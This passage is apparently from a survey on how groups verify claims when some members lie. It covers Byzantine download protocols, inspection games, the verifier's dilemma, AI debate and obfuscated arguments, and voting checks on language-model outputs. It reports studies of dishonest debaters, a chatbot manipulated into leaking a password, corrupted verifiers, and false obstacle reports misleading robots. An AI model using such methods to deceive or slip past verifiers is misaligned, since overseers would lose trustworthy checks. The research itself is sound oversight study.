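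Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings*, study a group that has to learn a long list of yes-or-no facts from a trusted source. Messages between peers are cheap, but looking up a fact is expensive. If k peers all cooperated, each would have to look up only n/k of the n facts. Augustine and colleagues show that sharing can work for any fraction of Byzantine peers below 100%. With high probability, each honest peer needs a number of lookups of order

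n log n / [(1 − z)k]

There are (1 − z)k honest peers, so this is only a logarithmic factor more than they would need if they divided the work perfectly among themselves.

The peers deal with one fact at a time. At first, each peer looks the fact up with a small probability and tells the others what it found. With high probability, enough honest peers do this to give the true answer substantial support. If only one answer has substantial support, the remaining peers accept it without looking the fact up. If both answers have it, the undecided peers become more likely to look the fact up with each round. Once a peer has settled on an answer, it permanently ignores everyone who supported the other one.

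The manipulators can therefore force extra lookups only by exposing many of their members. They can do this only a limited number of times before the honest peers ignore most of them. The method uses randomness so that the manipulators can't know in advance who will look up which fact. If the peers followed a fixed schedule, some honest peer would have to look up on the order of zn facts, which saves little when z is large.

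The savings appear only in large groups. For a million facts, the constants in the proof require at least about 6,700 honest peers. With 500,000 peers, 80% of them manipulative, the proof shows that each honest peer needs to look up at most about 2% of the facts. In the voter model, an agent that checked so few claims would almost always be misled at this z. In this setting, it can be right about nearly everything because its peers' checks cover the other facts and it remembers which peers have lied.

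The 2024 method assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so a peer can tell when it has heard from everyone who is going to answer. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) allows messages to take any finite time. A peer then can't wait for everyone, because manipulators may never answer, and the first replies may all come from manipulators.

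Once half or more of the peers are Byzantine, sharing saves little in this setting. In every run, at least one peer has to look up more than half the facts, and without randomness a peer may have to look up all of them. When the Byzantine fraction z is below one half, sharing works, and the number of lookups is of order n log n / [(1 − 2z)k]. Raising z from 0.2 to 0.45 multiplies that number by six, while the sample needed for a majority poll grows about 35-fold.

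Both results assume that the source is always right and gives every peer the same answer. If the county's record for the bridge were wrong, honest peers would look it up, agree on the wrong limit and ignore anyone who had read the sign correctly.

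## How thorough each check must be

Even a reliable record helps only agents that search it carefully enough. Merlino and colleagues give an example of how effort could translate into success. An agent looks in many places, each of which has a tiny chance of holding the answer. If that much searching turns up k answers on average, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − exp(−k)

One unit of effort (k = 1) therefore succeeds 63% of the time, two units 86% and three units 95%. In this example, further searching also stops helping once the agent has collected all the available information.

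Suppose honest agents spend effort k on every claim they receive. Using this success rate as q in the voter model with checks gives a tolerable fraction of

z = [exp(k) − 1] × e/(1 − e)

until k reaches the ceiling. The table shows the result for an acceptable error of e = 5%.

| Effort per claim | No ceiling | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
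| 2 | 34% | 34% | 21% |
| 3 | 100% | 47% | 21% |
| 4 | 100% | 47% | 21% |

With a ceiling of 80%, any effort beyond 1.6 units is wasted. Raising the ceiling can then help more than making checks more efficient. If a group already puts two units of effort into each claim, halving the resources each unit takes lets it put in four, but its tolerable fraction stays at 21%. Raising the ceiling to 90% lifts that fraction to 34% with no extra effort.

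Even 21% is optimistic, because it assumes that failed checks are scattered at random among agents and claims. If the ceiling exists because a fifth of the records are missing, persistent liars win on every claim that depends on those records, as they did with the county's lost bridge records. The average error is then at least 20%, so no fraction of manipulators is tolerable at e = 5%.

### One deep check or several shallow ones

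Without a ceiling, splitting effort between independent checks makes no difference. Two checks of one unit each both fail with probability exp(−1) × exp(−1) = exp(−2), which is also the chance that one check of two units fails. With a ceiling of 80%, a second checker adds nothing if the ceiling comes from missing records, but if it comes from individual lapses, two independent checkers together succeed 96% of the time, which is enough to withstand any fraction of manipulators at e = 5%.

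An agent with limited effort also has to choose between checking every claim lightly and checking fewer claims thoroughly. With one unit of effort available per claim, checking every claim gives q = 0.63, while checking a random half twice as deeply gives only 0.43. Light checks do better because the first effort spent on a claim is the most productive. But if starting a check uses half a unit, both approaches give about 0.39.

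Several shallow checks can also overlap. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes that validators regenerate random segments of a language model's output and compare them with the original. If a manipulator has altered two of 20 segments, the paper's formula gives one validator that checks ten different segments a 76% chance of finding an alteration. Ten validators that each check one segment have only a 65% chance, because some of them may pick the same segment.

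If 30% of validators are manipulative and hide what they find, these chances fall to 53% and 52%. The single deep check loses its advantage because it fails whenever its only validator is manipulative.

Segment checks are fast. In a test by Chong and colleagues, regenerating the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 792-token answer took 2.6 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for the whole answer. However, the method requires identical hardware and software, and it shows only that the stated model produced the text, so a false answer from that model would still pass.

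### What more checkers can and cannot fix

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, models people and language models that look for errors in one another's statements. He allows for errors that no checker of a given kind can see. If a share α of claims is false, a share c of those lies in this common blind spot, and each of m checkers independently catches any other false claim with probability s, the share of false claims left is

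α × [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m]

This version assumes that every false claim the checkers flag is fixed or rejected. With α = 10%, c = 20% and s = 50%, one checker leaves 6% of claims false, three leave 3%, and ten leave just over 2%. As with He and Yu's copies of one model, adding similar checkers can't remove the 2% in the blind spot.

Meanwhile, false alarms keep increasing as checkers are added. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and one flag sends a claim for review, three independent checkers send 14% of true claims for review and ten send 40%.

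Gutiérrez also models errors that keep reappearing. In his example, true statements turn false at a rate of 7.5% per unit of time, and agents correct their own false statements at a rate of 5%. Without outside checks, 60% of statements are false in the long run. Each additional agent raises the correction rate by 19 percentage points. One additional agent lowers the false share to 24%, and nine agents in total lower it to below 5%.

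Those figures assume that corrections can happen at any moment. If all checking happens in rounds instead, and the same numbers are used as probabilities per round, the false share never falls below 7%, however many agents take part. Even perfect checkers miss the errors that have appeared since the last round. To get below 7%, a group needs more frequent rounds or fewer new errors. Gutiérrez chose these numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from data. His conclusion that the false share approaches zero as agents are added holds only if checking is continuous and the agents have no shared blind spots.

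Requiring several approvals can limit false alarms. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol have one language model write an answer and several others vote on it. If too few approve, the first model writes a new answer and the others vote again.

The test used a maths problem in which the user insists on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini gave in or otherwise answered wrongly 62 times out of 100. Individual checkers were poor, approving 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. Yet with six checkers, only 15.6% of the 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

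In a second test, a customer tried to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Without checkers, the chatbot leaked it in 11 of 50 responses (22%). With six checkers, 3.2% of accepted responses leaked it. Part of that difference was luck, because only about 15% of the responses the chatbot wrote for the checkers to review were leaks. The checkers blocked 136 of those 168 leaks. Watts and Sokol report that a response needed four approvals out of six, but their predictions match their formula only if three were enough.

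Raising the number of checkers and the approval threshold together increases the advantage good answers have over bad ones in passing, and the failure rate falls exponentially with the total work. How fast it falls depends on the bad answers hardest to spot. If all wrong answers to the maths problem were equally easy to catch, each tenfold reduction in failures would add 3.8 times the work of producing an unchecked answer. Allowing for wrong answers that checkers approve more often raises this to 9.9 times.

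On that basis, Watts and Sokol predict one failure in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer. They extrapolate from a small sample of answers to one problem, and such a sample could easily miss a rare but convincing wrong answer. Their proof assumes that checkers vote independently on any given answer and that the answer they approve most often is a good one. If that answer is bad, adding checkers makes the system more likely to choose it.

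A manipulator would look for such an answer. The method also needs someone to propose good answers. If a manipulator writes every proposal, every accepted answer is bad, because the system keeps asking for new proposals until one passes.

### When the verifier is corrupted

A verifier that serves the whole group can pass the same mistake to everyone. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared a corrupted verifier with corrupted agents. Six agents, running on three language models, discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. In one attack, the verifier was biased towards accepting unsupported claims. In the others, one or two of the six agents spread false claims. The table shows the results without Jamshidi's defence, and gives a range where the paper's tables report different values for the same condition.

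| Attack | False claims injected | Share of claims false | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corrupted agents | 2,185 | 9.4–9.7% | 0.78–0.81 |
| One corrupted agent | 2,720 | 12.8% | 1.04–1.05 |
| One corrupted verifier | 3,140 | 14.5–16.4% | 1.21 |

The corrupted verifier did the most damage, but that attack also injected the most false claims. Differences in volume may also explain why two corrupted agents did less harm than one. Separate runs in which Jamshidi varied the volume of false claims suggest that about 12% of claims would be false at the volume used in the verifier attack. The corrupted verifier therefore seems to have done slightly more damage than volume alone would explain.

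Jamshidi's defence checks claims, gives less weight to agents whose claims fail, and excludes the worst offenders. With a working verifier, it reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. When he altered 20% of the verifier's decisions at random, 10.1% of claims were false and R was 0.97. At 30%, 11.9% were false and R was 1.07, so the defence no longer helped. At 40%, the group did worse than with no defence. The real verifier's ordinary error rates were well below these levels. Compared with human judgements of 1,000 claims, its false-positive rate was 4.1% and its false-negative rate was 5.7%.

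In the voter model, deliberate errors are more dangerous than inconclusive checks. Suppose half of all checks reveal the truth, 5% report the lie as true, and the rest find nothing. With z = 10%, the false reports raise the share of misled honest agents from 9% to 16%. Even with no manipulative peers, they would mislead 9%. At e = 5%, the group can't meet its goal if more than 2.6% of checks report the lie, regardless of how many peers are manipulative. Checking more often with the same corrupted verifier only gives it more chances to mislead.

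### Letting an opponent find the weak step

Some claims rest on arguments too long to check in full with the available resources. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI models debate such a claim in front of a weaker judge. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole argument if the opposing model can point to the step that fails.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how little the judge would have to do. Suppose a debater uses a 1,000-step calculation to conclude that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes. The debater first states the calculation's result at the halfway point. If the starting point is right and the conclusion is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so the opponent picks a half to dispute. They then split that half in the same way, and after ten halvings only one step is left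 for the judge to inspect. A million steps need 20 halvings. In a faster version, the debater writes out every step and the opponent names the one it disputes.

If the judge's answers are consistent, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side needs to do only slightly more work than the calculation itself takes. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so debate shifts work from the judge to the debaters.

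Human judges don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debater predict how people would vote. In their example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one study as clearly flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If its opponent objects, human raters vote on that one question. The model wins the dispute if the result is close enough to 75%.

The number of judgements needed on the disputed step depends on K, a measure of how strongly small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. Even at K = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million, and the number grows with the square of K. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The procedure guarantees a correct verdict only 60% of the time, so reaching 99% would take a majority vote across about 130 independent debates.

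The approach assumes that an honest agent is there to object. If a manipulator's opponent is drawn at random from the group, the opponent is also a manipulator with probability z, in which case the lie may go unchallenged. Allowing several opponents would help greatly, since only one has to find the bad step. With ten random opponents and z = 60%, the chance that all of them are manipulative is 0.6%. A majority vote among the same agents would usually be wrong. Manipulators could raise false objections, but the judge would need only one inspection to check each one.

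### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate Update* (2020), after testing debate with human judges and debaters. They had fixed several other problems with the procedure but had no fix for this one.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim means finding a factor, and there is no publicly known way to do that quickly on an ordinary computer. If the opponent disputes a range at random, it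 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one that contains a factor.

The 2023 guarantee avoids this problem by covering only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. An honest opponent can then find the mistake by going through every step. The guarantee doesn't apply to arguments too long to check this way, which are the ones where debate is most attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with a new procedure in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to choose one to dispute, and the debater then challenges an estimate. In the prime example, the opponent could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of being free of factors. Together, those estimates imply about one false claim, which is enough to cast doubt on an argument that needs all 1,000 to be true. If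 the debater doesn't know which claim is false either, it can't find an estimate that is badly wrong.

With this procedure, an honest debater can win using about as much computing as its opponent. But the result requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A true claim may therefore lose if its only proof depends on every one of 1,000 uncertain steps. Barnes praised the formal work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post that announced the procedure, but she didn't think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

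These procedures reduce the work a deep check takes, but they don't make the judge more accurate. If the judge is wrong about the final step 20% of the time, q cannot exceed 80%, and the tolerable fraction at e = 5% returns to 21%. A dishonest debater can make this worse by steering the dispute towards steps that judges tend to get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their 2023 results could extend to a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions.

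### Spot checks without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They propose procedures that use a single, untrusted model for conclusions that would still hold if a few intermediate answers were wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on a million human judgements and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. A false conclusion then requires more than 10,000 wrong answers, and 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks depends on the 1% margin, not on the length of the argument. Cryptographic methods verify the ordinary calculations between the judgements.

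Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more tolerant of errors by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps only if those people don't make the same mistake. Some tasks can't tolerate even one error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to misplaced commas in laws and contracts that have cost governments and companies millions of dollars. If one wrong passage among a million changes the meaning of a contract, 300 random checks will miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

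## Whether honest agents will pay for checking

In the formulas so far, the amount of checking is fixed, but agents decide for themselves how much to check. Let p be the chance that a claim is false, L the loss from believing a false claim, and c the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. A self-interested agent checks only if pL is greater than c. If a look-up costs one coin and believing a wrong weight limit loses the agent 20, checking is worthwhile when more than 5% of claims are false.

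### A game between a liar and a checker

Suppose the sender also responds to incentives. It gains 10 coins if the receiver believes its lie and loses 30 if a check exposes it. The sender would always lie if the receiver never checked, but it would never lie if the receiver always checked, so those checks would be wasted. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium, the sender lies and the receiver checks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from changing its behaviour.

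With gain G, penalty P and checking rate q, the sender breaks even on a lie when (1 − q)G = qP, which gives

q = G / (G + P)

The receiver breaks even on a check when the share of lies is c/L. With these numbers, the receiver checks 25% of claims and the sender lies 5% of the time, so 3.75% of all claims are lies that the receiver believes.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's stakes, so raising the penalty from 30 to 90 coins leaves the share of lies at 5% but lowers the checking rate from 25% to 10%. The receiver then believes more lies than before (4.5%). Halving the cost of a check halves the share of lies without changing the checking rate. If receivers choose freely how much to check, cheaper checks protect them better than harsher penalties.

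In equilibrium the receiver loses one coin per claim on average, the same as if it checked everything. It could do much better by making a binding promise to check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who becomes a "leader" by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the receiver committed to checking 26% of claims, the sender would lose 0.4 coins per lie on average. A rational sender would stop lying, and the receiver's cost would fall to 0.26 coins per claim. But once the lies stop, the receiver would be better off not checking, so something has to enforce the promise.

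Now suppose that only a fraction z of senders are manipulative, the others always tell the truth, and receivers can't tell them apart. In equilibrium, each manipulative agent lies half the time if z is 10% and a tenth of the time if z is 50%. Lies make up 5% of claims in both cases, so the additional manipulative agents do no more harm. If z is below 5%, manipulative agents can lie every time, because no receiver has a reason to check.

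This protection depends on the penalty, P. A liar that can drop an exposed identity and return under a new one loses little when caught. If P is zero, lying stays profitable at any checking rate below 100%.

### The verifier's dilemma

Designers of blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers, face the same problem because they rely on participants to verify one another's entries. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes the "verifier's dilemma" in three steps. If a system deters cheating, no rational participant cheats. If nobody cheats and checking takes effort, a verifier does best by reporting "Success" without checking. If all verifiers do that, the system no longer deters cheating.

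*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* shows that when verifiers report only "Success" or "Fail", a fixed reward for catching cheats no longer covers, on average, the cost of checking once cheating is rare enough. In the inspection game, lying therefore settles at a low rate instead of disappearing.

*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much miners could gain by skipping verification on Ethereum, which then relied on miners competing to add blocks of transactions. Miners earned fees for new blocks but nothing for verifying other miners' blocks, and verification delayed their own mining. In simulations using measured running times for about 324,000 transactions, a miner that skipped verification earned less than 2% extra at the block size of the time. With blocks 16 times as large, a miner with a tenth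 of the network's computing power earned about 22% extra. These are worst-case figures because they assume full blocks containing only transactions that are slow to verify.

Alharby and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a special participant deliberately produces invalid blocks. A miner that builds on one of these loses its reward when other miners reject its block. When 4% of blocks were invalid, skipping verification cost the same miner about 5% of its income at the 2020 block size. With the larger blocks, the miner still gained 13.6% by skipping, so 4% was not enough to deter it. The planted blocks also add work for honest miners, who have to verify and reject them.

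The bridge group could use this method. If somebody plants known falsehoods in 2% of claims and charges 60 coins for believing one, a one-coin check avoids an average of 1.2 coins in charges, even when nobody is lying. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes a different remedy based on peer prediction, a family of methods that reward participants according to how their reports compare with other participants' reports.

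### Zealots and free riders

Checks can expose a zealot's lies but cannot deter the zealot from lying. Honest agents may still check more when there are more zealots, because the claims they hear are more often false.

In this version of the voter model with checks, agents choose their own checking rate. Each check costs one coin, and each false belief costs 20. We assume that checks always succeed and that agents know what share of claims is false. They check more when that share is above 5% and less when it is below, so the share settles at 5% as long as zealots make up less than 5% of agents. The table compares this result with the checking rate that would minimize the honest agents' total cost.

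| Zealots | Checking rate agents choose | Honest agents misled | Cheapest rate for the group | Honest agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 4.0% | 44% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 39% | 3.1% | 62% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 79% | 1.0% | 89% | 0.5% |
| 5% or more | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When zealots are rare, agents check too little because each ignores the benefit of its checks to everyone who later copies it. With 1% zealots, checks and false beliefs together cost each honest agent one coin per claim, compared with 0.69 coins at the checking rate that is best for the group.

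Honest agents are also misled more often when there are fewer zealots. If the acceptable error e is 2%, this group fails its goal with 1% zealots and meets it with 4%. The result depends on agents knowing how common false claims are, and a group used to a low rate may not notice when manipulators arrive.

Neighbours can also free-ride directly on one another's investigations. *Rumor investigation in networks* (Fu and Yang, 2021) models a setting where investigating a false rumour may turn up a warning sign, and neighbours can see what each investigation finds. An individual investigates only if an intermediate number of its neighbours do. It doesn't investigate if many do, or if few do, perhaps in the latter case because its own search is unlikely to be enough.

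### Agents who already favour one side

Unlike agents in the voter model, those in the model of Merlino and colleagues have an opinion of their own to fall back on when they don't check. Two equal groups start with opposite views on a yes-or-no question, and every agent starts with confidence y, above one half, that its own side is right. When an agent first hears a message about the question, it chooses how much effort to spend on checking. It then passes on its opinion but can't prove that it has checked. It never reconsiders, and eventually a newcomer replaces it.

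The agent chooses effort α to maximize

x(α) + [1 − x(α)] × P − cα

Here x(α) is the chance that the check succeeds, and P is the agent's belief that its own side is right, given the message it heard. Being right is worth 1 to the agent, and each unit of effort subtracts c from that. The agent adds effort until the increase in x from one more unit, multiplied by its doubt (1 − P), falls to c.

A message that contradicts an agent's side raises more doubt than one that agrees with it, so agents put more effort into checking contrary messages. If checking is expensive enough, they check only those. With the exponential effort curve and no ceiling, a check of a contrary message then succeeds with probability

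h = (1 − y − c) / (1 − y − cy)

This is below 100% at any positive cost, so some agents on the wrong side always miss the truth and keep the rumour going. The table shows the results when y = 0.9 and agents meet both groups equally often.

| Cost of effort | Success against contrary messages | True opinions per false one | Share of opinions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 87% | 7.7 | 12% |
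| 0.08 | 71% | 3.5 | 22% |
| 0.10 or more | no checking | 1 | 50% |

Agents stop checking altogether when the cost reaches 1 − y, where y is how confident they were beforehand. If nobody checks, every agent repeats its own side's view, so others can learn from a message which side the sender is on but not who is right. An agent that started out 90% confident therefore still has only 10% doubt, and checking stops at a cost of 0.10. If agents were less confident (y = 0.7), checking would continue up to a cost of 0.30.

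The table starts at 0.06 because the model's assumptions fail at much lower values. Once true opinions outnumber false ones by more than nine to one, an agent with 90% confidence should believe a contrary message even if its check finds nothing. In an appendix, Merlino and colleagues show that when agents believe whatever they hear unless a check succeeds, any checking makes the rumour shrink until checking is no longer worthwhile. The rumour may become very rare but doesn't vanish.

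More communication spreads truth and rumour equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But Merlino and colleagues note that it could raise the cost of checking by using up agents' time. Manipulators could exploit this by flooding a group with messages. Raising the cost from 0.06 to 0.08 more than halves the ratio of true to false opinions. Segregation can also lower the ratio. At a cost of 0.06, it falls from 7.7 to 5 if 70% of an agent's meetings are with its own side, because agents hear more of the messages they don't check.

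When this model has a unique equilibrium, a one-off campaign of true messages has no lasting effect, but making checking easier does. Merlino and colleagues use this to explain why Facebook's "disputed" labels on posts had little success. They expect links to the articles disputing a post to work better, because links make checking easier. Merlino and Tabasso (2024) argue in *Optimal Verification of Rumors in Networks* that suppressing a rumour can backfire. Agents who check a rumour learn the truth, so a planner with a moderate budget for encouraging checks should sometimes let it circulate. This holds when information spreads slowly and checking can inform people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

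### Do partisans provoke enough extra checking?

Merlino and colleagues then assume that a fraction γ of each group are partisans, who never check and always repeat their side's view. They claim that the other agents respond by checking more, "so as to completely offset their presence". If so, the number of partisans would hardly matter, as long as the other agents can choose how much to check.

The proof starts from the observation that partisans lower a group's average success rate from h to (1 − γ)h. It then treats this average as something agents choose and concludes that partisans don't change it. To keep the average unchanged with 10% partisans and a cost of 0.06, the remaining agents would have to raise their success rate from 87% to 97%. With more than 13% partisans, they would need a success rate above 100%.

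An exact offset is also impossible in this example because of how the model's agents choose their effort. Their effort depends on their doubt, which depends on how common each opinion is. If the partisans' presence were completely offset, each opinion would be as common as it was without them, so agents would have the same doubt and make the same effort. They would then have no reason to do the extra checking that the offset requires.

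Applying that rule with partisans included gives

h = (1 − y − c) / [1 − y − (1 − γ)cy]

This falls as γ rises, so agents check less. The table shows the effect of 10% partisans at a cost of 0.06.

| | Success against contrary messages | True opinions per false one | Non-partisans on the wrong side who are misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partisans | 87% | 7.7 | 23% |
| 10% partisans, effort unchanged | 87% | 4.6 | 29% |
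| 10% partisans, effort adjusted | 78% | 3.3 | 40% |

Here the agents' response makes the problem worse instead of offsetting part of it. An agent that is 90% sure of its side expects most wrong opinions to come from the other side. Partisans make those opinions more common, so a contrary message is weaker evidence that the agent is wrong. This lowers the agent's doubt after hearing such a message from 46% to 27%, so it has less reason to check.

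The claim does hold in one special case. Agents who meet mostly their own side may also check messages that agree with them. If they do, and the curve is exponential with no ceiling, the share of non-partisans on the wrong side who are misled is c/(1 − y), however many partisans there are. The rumour still becomes more common overall as partisans increase, because all the partisans on the wrong side believe it.

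The paper appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2023. Merlino and colleagues posted a copy in the journal's format, which has the same proposition and proof.

Whether zealots prompt more checking therefore depends on what agents believe when they don't check. If they would otherwise copy a peer, more zealots means a greater risk of being misled, which gives them more reason to check. But agents who would otherwise trust their own side can dismiss contrary messages as the work of zealots, even when the messages are true.

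### Refusing to pass a claim on

An agent without the resources to check what it hears can still decline to repeat it. *Rumors and Social Networks* (Bloch, Demange and Kranton, 2018) studies a group that must choose between options 0 and 1. Unbiased agents want the correct option, while biased agents want option 1 regardless. At most one agent, picked at random, learns which option is correct and can start a message. The others can pass the message on or block it, but can't change it. Everyone knows who is biased and how the network is connected.

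Biased agents always send "1", so an unbiased agent that receives "1" has to consider where it could have started. Let b be the share of biased agents among the possible sources, and let π, which is below one half, be the initial probability that option 1 is correct. After receiving the message, an unbiased agent gives option 1 a probability of π/[b + (1 − b)π]. It passes the message on only if this is at least one half, which requires

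b ≤ π / (1 − π)

If π is 25%, up to a third of the possible sources can be biased. The less plausible a message was beforehand, the fewer biased agents it takes to discredit it.

The limit applies separately to each direction a message can come from. If agents broadcast anonymously to everyone and the overall share of biased agents is too high, unbiased agents ignore every "1". In a network, they can block messages from one part and still pass on messages from another, which is why Bloch and colleagues describe the network as a filter.

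Adding manipulators can then make their preferred option less likely to win. In an example from the 2014 working paper by Bloch and colleagues, eight agents stand in a line and only the fifth is biased. With π at 25%, every unbiased agent passes on what it hears, and the group picks option 1 about 43% of the time. If the fourth agent is biased too, the third and sixth agents each have five possible sources in the pair's direction, two of them biased, so they block any "1" that comes from the pair. The group then picks option 1 32% of the time.

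The unbiased agents are worse off too, because they also block true messages that have to travel through the biased pair. And the filter works only if agents know who the manipulators are. At the bridge, nobody can tell which two agents are lying, so the honest agents wouldn't know which messages to block.

### Random audits of language models

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested whether random checks could keep a language-model agent honest. A trader proposed trades to a risk manager, and GPT-4.1 played both roles. In one condition, the trader attached a short explanation and four checkable claims, such as whether the risk was within the limit. In the other, it submitted only the trade. The risk manager audited each proposal with a set probability. Each setting had five runs of 200 proposals.

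The risk manager approved more than 96% of acceptable trades close to the limits when they came with checkable claims. Without such claims, it approved about 9% of them when it never audited and none when it always audited. Much of this gap follows from the design, because the researchers had built in a rule that rejected unclear proposals without checkable claims. The result still shows that an agent that protects itself by rejecting whatever it can't check may turn away many true claims.

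The evidence that audits deter lying is weaker. Bańka and Chudziak derive the same condition for deterrence as in the inspection game, apart from the cost of writing explanations. The chance of detection must be at least the gain from a lie divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. They then varied the gain and penalty while auditing 30% of proposals, so the chance of detection could not exceed 30%.

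| Gain | Penalty | Detection needed to deter lying | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |

By that condition, the audits were too rare to deter a rational liar in the last two settings, yet almost no bad trades got through. In the main experiment, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even without audits. Something other than fear of audits must have kept the rate low, such as the model's reluctance to lie or the fixed rules that the risk manager applied to unaudited trades. The test with the largest temptation was run only with audits, so it can't show what they added.

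Bańka and Chudziak also varied how many of the four claims each audit examined. When audits examined one claim, 0.6% of approved trades broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when they examined all four. They take this to mean that spot checks deter rule-breaking. But no single-claim audit failed, while 26% of full audits did, so the spot checks missed inconsistencies that full audits caught. Each proposal was also a one-off, so the trader could not learn from being caught.

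Audits also lowered the two agents' combined payoff, from 1.64 per proposal with no audits to 1.54 when the risk manager audited everything, as the verifier's dilemma predicts when few lies would get through even without audits. A risk manager free to set its own audit rate would have had little reason to audit, and would have been unprepared for a trader that did lie.

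## Choosing which claims and which peers to check

Each check uses limited resources, so honest agents have to choose which few to make. A check is worth the loss it prevents by changing what the agent does, which decision theorists call the value of information. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the check revealed, the check is worth nothing, however likely the claim is to be a lie.

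### What one check is worth

Suppose an agent planning the lorry's route has one check left and three claims to consider. One peer says the bridge can carry the load, another says a tunnel is high enough, and a third says a filling station is open. The agent can avoid relying on any one of these claims by spending 30 coins, for example on a detour.

| Claim | Chance it is false | Loss from relying on it if false | Expected loss without a check | Expected loss with a check | Value of the check |
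|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10% | 200 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Tunnel | 90% | 200 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Filling station | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without a check, the agent uses the bridge, because the expected loss of 20 coins is less than the cost of the detour. With a check, it pays for the detour only in the 10% of cases where the claim is false. The agent distrusts the tunnel claim enough to take the detour without a check, so checking that claim helps only if it is true. The filling station isn't worth checking, since even a wasted stop costs less than the alternative.

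The agent should therefore check the claim it considers least likely to be false. Checking a randomly chosen claim would save 6.7 coins on average, so choosing the claim this way makes the check about 2.5 times as valuable.

Let p be the chance that a claim is false, L the loss from relying on it if it is, and A the loss from taking the safe alternative instead. If L is greater than A and the agent would otherwise rely on the claim, checking reduces the expected loss by p(L − A). If the agent would otherwise reject the claim, checking reduces it by (1 − p)A. Checking is most valuable when the agent is undecided, at pL = A. For the bridge, that is a 15% chance that the claim is false. Peers who nearly always lie need few checks because nobody relies on them.

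The same reasoning seems to favour checking close votes first, because one correction is more likely to change the result. According to *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), the value of such a check depends on how the margin relates to shared failures and to the verifier's own errors. If fifteen copies of one model make the same mistake, their vote is unanimous, and an agent that checks only close votes will miss the mistake.

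### Inspecting only the obstacles in the way

In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Khalid and Min (2026) simulated a warehouse and decided what to check based on the consequences. The language model coordinating the robots had already accepted a false report of obstacles from what appeared to be a safety authority. Each robot could see only two grid cells away, so it had to travel to check the report.

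Their method sends inspectors first to reported obstacles on some robot's remaining route. A robot heading for one of these keeps going if the inspectors can get into position before it arrives, and otherwise takes a temporary detour. Inspectors check the other obstacles only once the deliveries are finished or a robot can't complete its delivery without the result.

Khalid and Min measured how much further the robots travelled because of the false report. With 12 robots and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant obstacles, the selective method avoided 95% of the extra travel that believing the report would have caused. Halting the fleet while a few robots inspected everything caused nearly five times as much extra travel as believing the report.

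The pattern was similar across 12 combinations of fleet size and type of report. The selective method avoided between 60% and 100% of the extra travel in 11 of them. In the other, a fleet of three robots with a false obstacle reported on every route, it added 65% more extra travel than believing the lie did, because such a small fleet could hardly spare a robot to inspect. Methods that inspected everything at the outset did worse than believing the lie in all 12 combinations, though in one by only 5%.

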